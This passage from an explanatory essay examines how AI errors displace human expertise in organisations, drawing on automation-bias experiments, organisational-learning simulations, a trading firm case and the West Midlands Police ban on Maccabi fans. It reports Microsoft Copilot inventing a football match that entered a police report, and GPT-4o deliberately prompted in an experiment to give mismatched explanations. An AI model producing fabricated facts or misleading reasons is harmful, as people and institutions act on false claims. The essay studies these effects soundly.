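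However, the physicians had committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, which may have made them harder to sway. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of research comparing clinicians with laypeople, reports that both groups deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. People at work often see the AI's advice first, so 35% may be too low an estimate for them.

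The same data also support the objection that experts are often wrong too. When only one of the two was right, it was CORA in 171 cases and the physician in 48. If the physicians had always adopted CORA's answer, their accuracy would have been 87.5%, about five points higher than it was. They kept a wrong answer despite correct advice 61 times, and gave up a right answer because of wrong advice 17 times. Making physicians more suspicious of AI would improve their accuracy only if it prevented more of the 17 errors than it added to the 61.

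### Errors that outlast the tool

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested whether people keep making a system's errors after they stop using it. They invented a disease so that participants would have no earlier beliefs about it. Participants looked at images of tissue made up of 2,500 dark and light cells. Half the participants learned that tissue was diseased if most of its cells were dark, and the other half learned the reverse. Before starting, everyone practised and had to classify at least five out of six samples correctly.

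In the first experiment, 169 psychology students classified 60 samples. Half of the students saw a label, supposedly from an AI, above each image, and the other half saw no labels. The labels were correct for 50 samples and wrong for all ten samples in which 40% of the cells were dark and 60% were light. For these ten, a student who had learned that dark means diseased would see mostly light cells under the label "positive". Students with the AI misclassified an average of 2.21 of the ten samples, compared with 0.69 for students without it.

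The students had just learned the correct rule, and the evidence against the label was directly below it, so this is a fairly pure case of automation bias. But the students with the AI still classified nearly eight of the ten samples correctly. Results also varied widely between students (standard deviation 3.17), so some probably copied the wrong labels often while many rarely did.

In the second experiment, 100 people classified 60 samples with the AI's labels and then another 25 without them. A further 99 worked without labels throughout. After the labels were removed, the people who had worked with them kept making the same errors as the AI.

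This suggests that they had done more than copy the labels, because errors from copying should have stopped when the labels did. They may have learned a new rule from the AI. Its labels, including the wrong ones, all fit a single cut-off, with tissue counted as diseased once somewhere between 30% and 40% of its cells are dark. A person who learns this cut-off will misclassify the same samples as the AI, even without seeing its labels. The planner's belief about vibration could form in a similar way, from a series of outputs that are mostly right but all fit one wrong idea.

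The effect extends beyond invented diseases. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interacted with biased AI systems became more biased themselves. This happened across several kinds of task and AI system, including a widely used image generator.

There is much less evidence about professionals. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, which also found that warnings reduce the effect, cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues. A group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had guessed the model's criteria and begun to use them. But the study covers only one group, and the new criteria may not have been worse than the old ones.

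A year in a workshop is also very different from 25 images in an online session. Vicente and Matute's participants had no patients whose later health could show them that they were wrong. Mechanics find out when a pump they have repaired leaks again, which gives them a chance to drop the error. The experiments show that an error can persist after the tool is removed, but they did not test whether it can persist through months of contrary experience.

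### Correct advice with a wrong explanation

In all of these studies, the advice was wrong. At the plant, the model's predictions were good, but the planner got the reason wrong. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, tested a similar case by giving people correct advice with incorrect explanations.

The researchers recruited people in the United States through an online platform and analysed the results of 160, in four groups of 40. Participants had to say whether a building was Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, a task chosen because most people know little about it. Everyone first read a short description of the three styles and classified six images alone. They then classified 12 images with support that depended on their group. One group had no AI, and another saw only GPT-4o's classifications, which were always correct. The remaining two groups also saw explanations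 of up to three sentences. The explanations matched the classifications for one of these groups, but for the other the researchers had prompted GPT-4o to give reasons that did not fit, such as describing features of Art Deco to justify the correct answer "Art Nouveau". Participants could reopen the descriptions of the styles during this stage.

Finally, everyone classified six new images without any AI and described each style in their own words. A language model graded the descriptions.

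| Group | Accuracy on the 12 images | Unaided accuracy afterwards | Score for the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Advice with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Advice with incorrect explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The people who had read incorrect explanations still scored 12 points higher than the people who had no AI. Each of their 12 images was labelled with the correct style, and people can learn to recognise a style from labelled examples even if the accompanying reasons are wrong.

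The group with incorrect explanations scored nine points lower than the group with correct ones, which is about half an image out of six. The p-value was .085 after correction for multiple comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the explanations made no difference, and researchers usually want it below .05. Spitzer and colleagues set their limit at .10 and so count the result as significant, but they also used a one-sided test, which checks only for harm. The gap between the incorrect-explanation group and the advice-only group was two points, with a p-value of .356. So there is some evidence that incorrect explanations are worse for learning than correct ones, but almost none that they are worse than no explanation.

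The written descriptions fit the idea of false learning a little better. The group with incorrect explanations scored lowest. Its difference from the advice-only group had a p-value of .046, but its difference from the group without AI could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, these participants got better at naming styles but no better, or slightly worse, at saying what distinguishes them. A planner in the same position could forecast pump failures well for years, and his mistake would come out only when somebody asked him which seal to order.

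Incorrect explanations also made people more likely to reject correct advice. The advice on the 12 images was always correct, so every mistake meant that someone had rejected it. People given incorrect explanations did this for 14.0% of images, compared with 7.5% for people given correct explanations (p = .021). Some people in the first group may have noticed that the reasons did not fit and distrusted the answer as well.

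Spitzer and colleagues call their finding a misinformation effect, a term from research on how false information distorts people's accurate memories of events they have witnessed. Spitzer's participants were novices who had read a short description of each style a few minutes earlier, so they had very little knowledge to displace. The experiment is therefore better evidence about newcomers learning from an AI than about people like Marta.

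### How people use explanations

Explanations can also change the minds of people with more knowledge, but only selectively. In *Expl(AI)ned*, Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) ran one experiment with laypeople in an investment game and another with property professionals who estimated the asking prices of German apartments. Some participants worked alone, some saw an AI's predictions, and some also saw how much each feature had contributed to a prediction. The explanations changed how much weight people gave to the information in front of them. They also changed people's general beliefs about what matters, and this affected how they acted in related tasks.

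Participants adjusted this picture more readily when an explanation agreed with what they already believed, the same confirmation bias that Wan and colleagues found. At the plant, Marta would probably discount a chart that ranks vibration first, because it contradicts what she has seen in the scrap bin. The planner, who has studied vibration charts for years, would become more confident in his mistaken view. Explanations may therefore change experts' minds less than they strengthen the views of people already inclined towards the wrong answer.

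People sometimes learn nothing from an explanation. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022), Gajos and Mamykina had people make decisions about nutrition with a simulated AI. Participants who saw both a recommendation and an explanation made better decisions than they did alone, but learned nothing that helped them later. Participants who saw only the explanation did learn, apparently because having to reach the answer themselves made them think about the reasons. This result is partly reassuring, because someone who accepts an answer without reading the explanation will not learn its mistakes either. It also means that an explanation is a poor way to make people check the answer.

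*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which some people screened proposals alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and others saw both the recommendations and the AI's written reasons for them. The written reasons made screeners more likely to go along with the AI, but their decisions were no better, measured against experts' in-depth evaluations, than those of screeners who saw only the recommendations. Both groups with AI did better than the group without it. A firm that required written reasons as a safeguard would therefore not have improved its decisions by doing so.

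### Whose belief has to change

There is strong evidence that both novices and professionals follow wrong advice. They do so in several medical tasks, whether the errors are planted or the system's own, and become less accurate than they are alone. The evidence for carry-over is strong only for laypeople doing simple tasks soon after they used the tool. The best evidence that people give up correct answers comes from Chanda and colleagues, whose study found that physicians did so in about a third of 48 decisions. None of these experiments tests a belief like Marta's, which rests on years of handling the same pumps.

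The second premise does not require Marta to change her mind, because the planner controls the plant's checklist. He knows little about seals, so on this question he is more like the inexperienced radiologists than like Marta, and the evidence about novices applies to him. It also matters little whether the error carries over into his own thinking, since he needs to follow the wrong claim only once, when he rewrites the checklist.

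In the invented example for the five premises, this step had a probability of 0.5, but Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that the probability varies too much for one number to cover every case. The physicians in their study gave up a right answer in 8% of cases when they thought the citations did not support the wrong one, and in 65% when they thought a citation did. The chance of adoption therefore depends on how a claim is presented as well as on who receives it. Someone with no rival belief is much more likely to adopt a claim that comes with a plausible citation than Marta is to adopt the same claim presented as a bare score.

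## How a wrong belief spreads through an organisation

The third premise is that the wrong claim spreads faster than people correct it. Once the planner has rewritten the checklist, other people at the plant start to learn from it. They may all accept the vibration claim before anyone corrects the checklist, or someone may correct it while most of them still know about the seal.

Most of the evidence on how wrong beliefs spread through an organisation comes from simulations. Sturm (2023), in *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance*, explains that effects on a whole organisation are difficult to observe, so research on them has been largely theoretical. A simulation shows what follows from a set of rules about how people learn from each other, but not whether people in a real company follow those rules. There are also observations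 of real people, from an experiment and an investment firm, and in both cases what spread from the machine was mostly useful.

### March's simulation

The best-known model of how beliefs spread through an organisation is in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991). Exploration means trying new possibilities, and exploitation means using and refining what the organisation already knows. March simulated an organisation's 50 members and their shared beliefs, called the organisational code.

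Reality in the simulation has 30 facets, one of which might be whether the solvent attacks the seals. The computer randomly sets the true value of each facet to 1 or -1. A member's belief about each facet is 1, -1 or 0, where 0 means no opinion. These beliefs are also random at the start, so an average member is right about ten facets, wrong about ten and undecided about ten. The code, which at the plant would include the repair checklist, starts at 0 on every facet.

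In each round, members learn from the code. Where the code holds 1 or -1 and a member believes something else, the member switches to the code's value with probability *p*₁. (March's *p*₁ and *p*₂ are unrelated to the probabilities of the five premises.) Where the code holds 0, members keep their current beliefs.

The code also changes in each round, but only in response to members who are right about more facets than it is. If most of this better-informed group disagree with the code on a facet, the code switches to their view with probability

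1 − (1 − *p*₂)ᵏ,

where *k* is the number of people in the group who disagree with the code on that facet minus the number who agree with it. The parameter *p*₂ sets how readily the code changes. Suppose *p*₂ is 0.1 and the group has seven people. If five disagree with the code and two agree, *k* is 3 and the code changes with a probability of 27%. If all seven disagree, *k* is 7 and the probability is 52%.

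Nobody in the simulation checks a belief against reality. The computer uses the true values only to find which members are better informed than the code. *The Lost Experiment in Exploration and Exploitation* (Kavanagh, 2011) points out that the code can therefore identify the experts but not which of their beliefs are true. The code adopts their mistakes along with their knowledge, and the members then learn those mistakes from the code.

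March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of settings. The members' beliefs always ended up matching the code, and after that nothing changed, even though some of those beliefs could be wrong. The final beliefs were most accurate when the code changed quickly and the members learned from it slowly. Fast learning helped members at first, because the code was usually more accurate than their own beliefs. But the code can improve only through members who disagree with it, and fast learning left fewer of them.

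### One wrong facet

A simplified case shows how this could displace a correct belief. Suppose all 50 members know that the solvent attacks the seal. Someone then copies a machine learning model's wrong claim about this into the code without review, and the code stays frozen from then on. The freeze is an addition to March's model.

In each round, a member who still holds the correct belief keeps it with probability 1 − *p*₁. After *t* rounds, the expected number who still hold it is 50(1 − *p*₁)ᵗ.

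| Rounds | Still correct if *p*₁ = 0.1 | Still correct if *p*₁ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 25 |
| 5 | 30 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | Almost none |
| 20 | 6 | Almost none |

If the code never changes, everyone eventually gives up the correct belief, and *p*₁ affects only how long this takes. Slow learning then helps only if somebody uses the extra time to correct the code.

### How dissenters can repair the code

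March's own rule would usually repair this error in the first round. If all 50 members are better informed than the code, *k* is 50, and the code returns to the correct value in that round with a probability above 99%, even with *p*₂ at only 0.1. The losses in the table therefore depend on the freeze. A real organisation comes close to a freeze if only the planner can edit the checklist and he doesn't listen to the mechanics.

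The code is less likely to be corrected when fewer people are better informed than it is. Suppose there are five, they all know about the seal, and *p*₂ is again 0.1. In the first round, *k* is 5 and the code has a 41% chance of changing. If it doesn't, some of the five may adopt the code's belief before the next round, and each switch lowers *k* by two. After two switches, *k* is 1 and the chance falls to 10%. After a third, most of the group share the code's belief, so it stays wrong.

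If the same five people stay in the group throughout, they correct the code in time in 84% of cases when *p*₁ is 0.1, but in only 47% when *p*₁ is 0.5. So when the code can change, the speed of copying affects both how long the correct belief lasts and whether the organisation recovers.

The rule has another weakness that matters for machine learning systems. Suppose a good model has made the code right on 27 of the 30 facets, while the best-informed member is right on 22. No member is better informed overall, so the code keeps its mistake about the seal even though all 50 members know the answer. A member could later overtake the code by learning enough of what it has right while keeping her belief about the seal, but she might give up that belief first.

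The plant would make the same mistake if its managers ignored Marta about the solvent pumps because the model is more accurate overall.

### Keeping disagreement alive

March also tested organisations in which some members learned fast (*p*₁ = 0.9) and others slowly (*p*₁ = 0.1). These mixed organisations ended up knowing more than organisations in which everyone learned at the same average speed. Before the beliefs converged, the slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners gained most from it. A member has no obvious personal reason to learn slowly when everyone else is learning fast, so an organisation may end up with too few slow learners. Marta is a slow learner in this sense. Her refusal to accept the vibration claim could help everyone else at the plant, but her colleagues may just think she is stubborn.

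New staff can also bring in different beliefs. In another version, each member had some chance of leaving in each round, and a recruit with random beliefs replaced anyone who left. Moderate turnover improved the code when members learned quickly from it. The recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced, but they were sometimes right where the code was wrong. When members learned slowly, turnover made the code worse. Losing Marta is therefore a poor way to get new ideas, especially since a random recruit has only a one-in-three chance of being right about the seal. Recruits also help less if the organisation hires people who already agree with the code.

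Disagreement is particularly valuable when the world changes. March gave each facet of reality a 2% chance of changing in each round. Without turnover, the organisation's code improved for a while and then became no better than guessing, because once everyone agreed, nobody held a different belief that the code could learn from when reality changed. When each member had a 10% chance of being replaced in each round, the code stayed moderately accurate.

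The simulation starts with a wide variety of beliefs, but real organisations have to work to get that variety. Kavanagh recounts that when March was recruiting staff in the 1960s as the first dean of social sciences at the University of California, Irvine, he looked for people with interesting ideas and expected more of his choices to fail than to succeed. The model also leaves out conversations between members. Kavanagh lists later versions that let members learn from each other or that add a hierarchy. Both would matter at the plant, because Marta could explain the seal to a mechanic directly and the planner could overrule them both.

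### Adding machine learning systems

In *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning* (2021), Sturm, Gerlach and colleagues simulated organisations in which people and machine learning systems both add to what the organisation knows. They had three main findings.

Machine learning can reduce the need for people to explore when the system has a high initial learning capability, which takes a large investment to set up. Such a system can supply new ideas, so people can learn at their own pace.

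Another finding was that adjustments people made to the systems usually helped, but the effect depended on how capable the system was at the start and on whether people were exploring new ideas or exploiting existing knowledge.

| System's initial learning capability | When people exploit | When people explore |
|---|---|---|
| Low | More adjustment helps, but by less and less | More adjustment helps, by more and more |
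| High | The effect weakens as adjustment increases | Adjustment helps up to a point, then does harm |

The harm occurs when people who are exploring make many adjustments to a capable system. March's model suggests this may be because people who explore hold many untested beliefs. If they keep adjusting a good system to fit those beliefs, they may replace correct knowledge with mistakes. Human correction is therefore not a safeguard in itself. Marta's adjustment would improve the pump model, but the planner's might make it worse.

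When the environment changed, knowledge from machine learning helped organisations keep up, provided that people continued to explore and the organisation quickly recorded what its most knowledgeable members believed. The faster the environment changed, the more valuable capable systems became. Sturm and colleagues conclude that organisations should never remove people from the process completely, and that IT departments should not adjust the systems alone, because the work requires experts who understand the problem.

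These results describe how well an organisation learns overall. An organisation could gain ten correct beliefs from a system, lose Marta's, and still have more correct beliefs than before.

### An AI that learned from people

Language models raise a further problem because much of what people learn from them originally came from other people. Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) simulated this in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* by extending Alan Rogers's 1988 model.

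This version of Rogers' model has 1,000 agents in a world where one behaviour works best. In each step, there is a 1% chance that the best behaviour changes. Agents with the best behaviour have a 93% chance of surviving the step, and the others have an 85% chance. An agent can investigate the world, which succeeds 62.7% of the time once the penalty for investigating is included, or copy another agent without a penalty. New agents inherit their way of learning from the survivors.

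Free copying eventually leaves agents no more likely to have the right behaviour, a result called Rogers' paradox. Copying does well at first, so more agents copy. Fewer then investigate the world, and copiers increasingly pick up behaviour that is out of date. This shift stops when copying works no better than investigating. About 58% of agents then have the right behaviour, the same share as if copying were impossible.

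Collins and colleagues then added an AI system that matches the population's average knowledge after every step and that people can learn from without penalty. The share stayed at 58%, and it did not rise when learning from other people carried a larger penalty than learning from the AI, or was less reliable. This AI passes on what people have found out but makes no observations of its own.

They also tried making the AI unavailable whenever agents could expect to do better by investigating. Agents relied on it much less, but their collective knowledge did not improve. It did improve when agents looked at the AI's answer and then investigated for themselves if they rejected it. If the AI's answer is right with probability *s* and an agent's own investigation succeeds with probability *i*, this strategy succeeds with probability

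1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *i*).

With *s* at 0.58 and *i* at 0.627, the formula gives 84% in a single step. This assumes that agents recognise every wrong answer. If they recognised only half of them and never rejected a right one, the figure would be 71%. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study sometimes gave up right answers for wrong ones, so perfect recognition is unrealistic. The strategy also helped less when the world changed very quickly.

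Collective knowledge fell when the AI updated too rarely, because it passed on outdated behaviour. The damage was greater in a fast-changing world. An AI that could investigate the world itself raised collective knowledge if it did so accurately and using few resources. If it used few resources but was often wrong, collective knowledge fell unless agents checked its answers. This last case is the closest to displacement, because the AI adds new errors instead of repeating people's old ones.

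Collins and colleagues also simulated agents whose own ability to learn fell by 10% each time they learned from the AI. Even with checking, they ended up knowing less than agents whose ability stayed the same. When they could also learn from other people, even though this took more effort, they gradually moved away from the AI and their collective knowledge stayed high.

### A machine's discovery that people kept

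Useful findings spread through the same kinds of copying. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,155 people that tested whether people would keep a strategy that a machine had discovered.

Participants made ten moves through a network of links that each added or subtracted points. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because this led to links worth 400 points each. People tend to avoid early losses, so they rarely find this strategy. The machine players found it after practising on 1,000 networks, while human players practised on six in the five minutes they had.

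The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 of them, the first generation had three machines and five people, and all later players were human. The other 15 populations had only people. From the second generation on, each participant saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Participants knew that some players might be machines but not which ones.

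In the second generation of the mixed populations, 90% of participants chose to learn from a machine. In nine of the 15 populations, at least one person in every later generation used the machine's strategy, although the machines had played only in the first. In the other six, people learned the strategy but later lost it. In the human-only populations, one person out of 600 discovered it, and four others learned it from that person.

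People also understood what they had learned. In the mixed populations, about 30% to 50% of participants in each later generation described in their own words the strategy of accepting losses. The mixed populations scored about 405 points more than the human-only populations in the second generation and 229 points more in the fifth.

This shows that correct knowledge people learn from a machine can outlast the machine. The participants had a great advantage because they could see accurate scores before choosing whom to copy. Brinkmann and colleagues also ran a simulation in which agents copied either the best performer or somebody at random. Adding machines helped the population adopt hard-to-discover strategies, but only when agents copied the best performer.

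The experiment did not test misleading scores, which the plant would have if its repair log gave the wrong causes. People would then copy an error because it scored well, just as Brinkmann's participants copied a good strategy.

### Traders and a machine that learned from each other

Sturm's thesis includes a case from Allianz Global Investors, an asset management firm. Its traders carry out orders for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. For each order, they choose one of more than 190 trading algorithms, which are fixed sets of rules, supplied by outside brokers, for timing and dividing up the trade. The firm measures how well each choice worked by comparing the price the trader got with a benchmark price.

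The firm also built a machine learning system that chose algorithms and traded by itself. The traders had limited it to 22 algorithms and chosen the four market features it could use. It learned from 5,493 of its own trades and about a thousand of theirs. In February 2021, the firm began showing the traders the system's advice on their own orders. Sturm compared the 56 trading days before this with the 40 days after.

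Before the traders saw any advice, their choices matched what the system would have recommended in 5.3% of trades. Afterwards they matched in 34.0%. Some of this increase may have come from the traders receiving more orders of the kind the system usually handled. When the advice began, the firm also had the system pass up a random third of the trades it would normally have made, to balance the work between the system and the traders.

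The traders followed the advice less often in difficult markets, where the system had fewer examples to learn from. They told the researchers that they used it partly to reflect on what the whole firm had tried and to find options that nobody had explored. When the researchers retrained the system on the traders' own trades, it began to recommend different algorithms for some common situations. It also kept recommending one algorithm that the traders had often rejected, so it did not simply copy them.

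Trading results across the traders and the system were better in the second period. The improvement was statistically significant (p = .007) but small. The ranks Sturm reports imply that a randomly chosen trade from the second period beat one from the first about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Small gains can still be worth a lot to a firm that trades billions of euros a month. The traders also did slightly better when they followed the advice more closely, although they may have followed it more often on easier orders.

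The study did not include a comparison group that traded without advice over the same period, so changes in the market could explain some of the improvement. One of the researchers also worked at the firm as a trader and helped introduce the system. The case is good evidence that traders and a system can influence each other, but weaker evidence that this improved the trading.

### Why the plant is more vulnerable

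The evidence that a wrong claim can spread faster than people correct it comes from the simulations, because no wrong claim took over in the experiment or the trading firm. Those two observed cases do show which conditions helped people benefit from a machine's findings, and the plant lacks most of them.

Traders can measure the result of each trade against a benchmark, but mechanics have to wait until a pump leaks again. That result is much less useful if everyone has changed their mind before it arrives. Suppose the mechanics consult the checklist once a week, and a pump with the wrong repair takes twelve weeks to leak. If each mechanic has a 10% chance per week of accepting the vibration claim, about 14 out of 50 will still blame the seal when the first pump fails, and they can explain why it leaked. If the chance is 50%, almost certainly nobody will be left who can explain it.

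Fast copying can also remove the evidence needed to tell whether a belief is wrong. The traders went against the advice in about two-thirds of their trades even after it became available, so the firm could compare those results with the results of following it. If all the mechanics follow the new checklist, they will realign the shaft on every pump and never fit Marta's seal. The planner will see pumps fail but have none with the new seal to compare them with.

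He could avoid this by fitting the new seal to a random third of the solvent pumps and realigning the shafts on the rest. Marta's remedy would stay in use, and after a few months the plant would have a fair comparison of the two repairs.

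## How a model's claims gain authority over experts

The fourth premise is that the wrong claim gains authority over the rival knowledge. A claim has authority in an organisation when people can act on it without defending it, while anyone who disagrees has to argue their case. The vibration claim gains authority when the planner writes it into the checklist. After that, a mechanic can realign a shaft without explaining why, but Marta has to justify fitting a seal.

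The evidence for this premise comes from studies of real organisations, which can show how a claim came to prevail but not how often this happens.

### A match that never took place

On 6 November 2025, Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham without any Maccabi supporters in the ground. The city council's safety advisory group, which gathers advice from the police and other bodies about public events, had excluded them three weeks earlier, as West Midlands Police had recommended. A police report to the group was later found to mention a match between Maccabi and West Ham United on 9 November 2023 that never took place. Someone in the force had got it from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

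Two official accounts describe what happened. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives the preliminary views of the police inspectorate, which Cooke headed, after 20 interviews and a review of about 200 documents. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026) is a report by a cross-party committee of MPs who questioned the force's leaders twice.

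The information was passed on several times. On 1 October, a West Midlands officer held a video call with the Dutch commanders who had policed Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024, when there was serious disorder. Nobody recorded the call. The officer took notes by hand, turned them into an email and disposed of the notes. After the call and a review of official Dutch reports, the force dropped its plan to accommodate Maccabi's supporters.

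On 7 October, the force's silver commander briefed the safety group in person. (In a British police operation, a gold commander sets the strategy, a silver commander plans how to carry it out, and bronze commanders run particular functions, such as intelligence.) Cooke found nothing materially inaccurate in this briefing apart from a colleague's remark about the number of flags burned in Amsterdam.

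The next day, the gold commander recommended that the group review whether away supporters should attend. The group's chair replied that there had been "challenge" to the idea and asked for a "slightly more clear rationale". The gold commander answered in a letter dated 10 October, which contained several doubtful statements about Amsterdam. The Home Affairs Committee found that some of them came from an AI search. On 16 October, officers briefed the group again without repeating the letter's errors, and the group decided on the ban.

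The false match appeared a week after that decision, so it played no part in it. After public criticism and pressure from the government, the group met again on 24 October for what its chair called "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The silver commander wrote a report for the meeting, apparently with approval from the most senior level of the force. The report repeated the letter's errors and added more, including the false match against West Ham.

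The errors then spread further. One officer told the inspectorate that the force had based its main media messages on the silver commander's report. In November, the force also told MPs that 500 to 600 Maccabi fans had deliberately targeted Muslim communities in Amsterdam, a claim that Dutch police denied.

### Who could have checked

The person who ran the Copilot search could have checked a list of past fixtures for the match, and so could the force's intelligence staff. But Cooke found that some of the material in the report had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the bronze commander for intelligence had no part in preparing it. The silver commander who wrote the report and the senior officers who approved it could also have asked for a source.

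The safety group had another chance to check the police's claims. Its chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The Home Affairs Committee accepted that the group would not have wanted to second-guess its partners, but pointed out that the events in Amsterdam were a matter of public record. The police had also sent an unusually large and senior team to the meetings. Cooke concluded that the force argued so emphatically that the group had little or no option but to agree.

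The elected police and crime commissioner, whose job includes holding the chief constable to account, told MPs in December that he was satisfied with the chief constable's confidence in the intelligence. In the same session, he quoted at length from a Dutch inspectorate report that contradicted that intelligence.

Four reviewers who each independently catch half of the wrong claims would let only one in 16 through. If each later reviewer relied on the one before instead of checking, the four together would catch only half, and if the first did not check either, they would catch none.

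The safety group trusted the police and did not know that an AI system was involved, so nobody in the group had to trust one over an expert. The claim gained authority as it moved from a search result to a police report, and lost any mention of its origin along the way. People who know that a claim came from an AI assistant can at least decide how far to trust assistants.

The chair did challenge the force by asking for a clearer rationale, but this may have made things worse, because the force responded with more material, some of it false. Asking for reasons is different from checking them, and an assistant makes it easy to produce more. Lane and colleagues' field experiment on screening proposals found something similar. Written reasons made people agree with the AI more often without improving their decisions.

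### One fault among several

The false match attracted a lot of attention, but it was one of eight inaccurate statements that Cooke listed from the report of 24 October. The other seven were about the match in Amsterdam.

| Statement in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi's latest match in the UK was against West Ham | No such match took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders said 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
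| More than 200 of the visiting fans had links to the Israeli armed forces | The force had merged several sources and stated the result as fact |
| 500 to 600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities on purpose | Fans targeted individuals, not residential communities |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one such case, and official reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
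| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | Official reports mentioned one assault on one driver, and damage to other vehicles |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi supporter ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Several police officers were injured | One officer suffered hearing loss |

All seven statements about Amsterdam made the disorder, or the supporters' part in it, look worse than the evidence did. Cooke attributed this to confirmation bias, meaning that officers had come to see Maccabi's fans as the main danger and accepted material that fitted this view. The Home Affairs Committee agreed, and added that the force was anxious to avoid a repeat of the significant disorder caused by visiting Legia Warsaw fans in 2023. The committee could not rule out that local political pressure had played a part.

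It is hard to say how many of the seven errors came from Copilot. The MPs saw confidential evidence that "some of the key claims" about Amsterdam came from it, but they did not publish a list. At least one error seems to have come from a person. The figure of 5,000 officers was real but referred to Paris, and the chief constable, Craig Guildford, later called it a "professional assumption".

The force and the Dutch police also disagreed about what the Dutch commanders had said on the video call. Guildford stood by his officer's account and suggested that politicians had pressed the Dutch to change theirs. Without the notes or a recording, nobody can settle exactly what the commanders said. But the Dutch police's later account of the disorder broadly agrees with a letter from Amsterdam's mayor in November 2024 and an official Dutch report from May 2025. Both predate the dispute in Birmingham,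 so pressure from it cannot explain them. The Dutch police did confirm the force's claim that they had said they would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again, although they were referring to the confrontation between the fans and local people, not only the fans' behaviour.

The force also had reliable intelligence that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to arm themselves, and both inquiries accepted that the match was high-risk. The force could have argued for the ban on those grounds without any of the eight statements. Instead, it stressed the danger from the visitors, and the evidence it collected to support this became less accurate over time.

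An AI assistant is useful to people in this position because it quickly supplies material that suits their argument. Confirmation bias then leads them to accept its claims, as automation bias does in the laboratory. Copilot's claims about Amsterdam supported what the officers already thought, so they did not have to defer to it against their own judgement.

### Displacement or contamination?

The false match is a clear case of contamination. It entered the force's records and the safety group's papers, but neither inquiry reported that anyone had held a correct belief about Maccabi's previous UK matches for it to displace.

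The claim about the river comes closer to displacing correct knowledge. According to Cooke, the force had already reviewed Dutch reports which correctly recorded that a Maccabi supporter was the one thrown into the water when the safety group received the opposite account. The silver commander had also given a largely accurate briefing on 7 October, before he wrote the inaccurate report.

This was displacement only if the correct version had guided the force and the wrong one came from the model, and neither is certain. Officers may have read the Dutch reports without taking in this detail. The wrong version may have come from Copilot, a misunderstanding on the video call or someone's faulty memory.

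It is also unclear how much the AI-derived claims affected the decision. The force had recommended a review of away supporters' attendance two days before the letter of 10 October. The briefing on 16 October left out the letter's errors, though Cooke thought the commanders would still have had them in mind. The false match could have had an effect only when the decision was reconsidered on 24 October, after the ban was in place.

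### Six weeks of wrong explanations

On 1 December, MPs asked Guildford where the West Ham match had come from. He blamed "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search had produced it. On 6 January, he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. Another member of the force had meanwhile told the inspectorate that the match came from Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford wrote to the MPs on 12 January to confirm this and apologise, six weeks after his first denial and eleven weeks after the safety group had received the report.

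The Home Affairs Committee concluded that Guildford had not misled it on purpose, because nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing. But others in the force knew by then, and the MPs criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity". They also saw evidence that whoever used Copilot was not authorised to.

This last detail may explain part of the delay. Someone who uses a tool without permission has an incentive to keep quiet about it, and a chief who believes that his force does not use AI has no reason to look for an AI error. West Midlands Police's false belief that it did not use AI made the other false claim harder to find.

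The MPs made five recommendations, and none of them mentions AI:

- The next permanent chief constable should continue to rebuild trust with the Jewish community. The force had failed to consult local Jewish representatives before it recommended the ban.
- The force's leaders should promote transparency and attention to detail.
- A government review should consider whether safety groups need more guidance on challenging evidence, and whether some decisions should go to a higher level.
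- Elected politicians should not sit on safety groups.
- The government should consider a special category for football matches of national significance.

This approach is reasonable, because most of the errors have no proven link to Copilot and a safety group that challenged its evidence properly could catch false claims of any origin. But none of the recommendations would require an officer to tell the next reader which sentences came from an AI assistant. The general call for transparency covers this only loosely, and Guildford's two wrong explanations show that even a chief constable could not find out by asking. The recommendations also do not address unauthorised use, although a force can hardly check for AI errors if its staff hide their use of AI.

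### A sales department that changed what it valued

In Birmingham, the claims gained authority within weeks, but a model can also do so slowly, through many small changes in how an organisation works. *Make way for the algorithms* (Pachidi, Berends and colleagues, 2021) follows the introduction of an algorithmic tool in a sales organisation. Its staff at first relied on a deep understanding of customers, gained through personal contact and strong relationships, but by the end the organisation relied on a model's predictions from large datasets.

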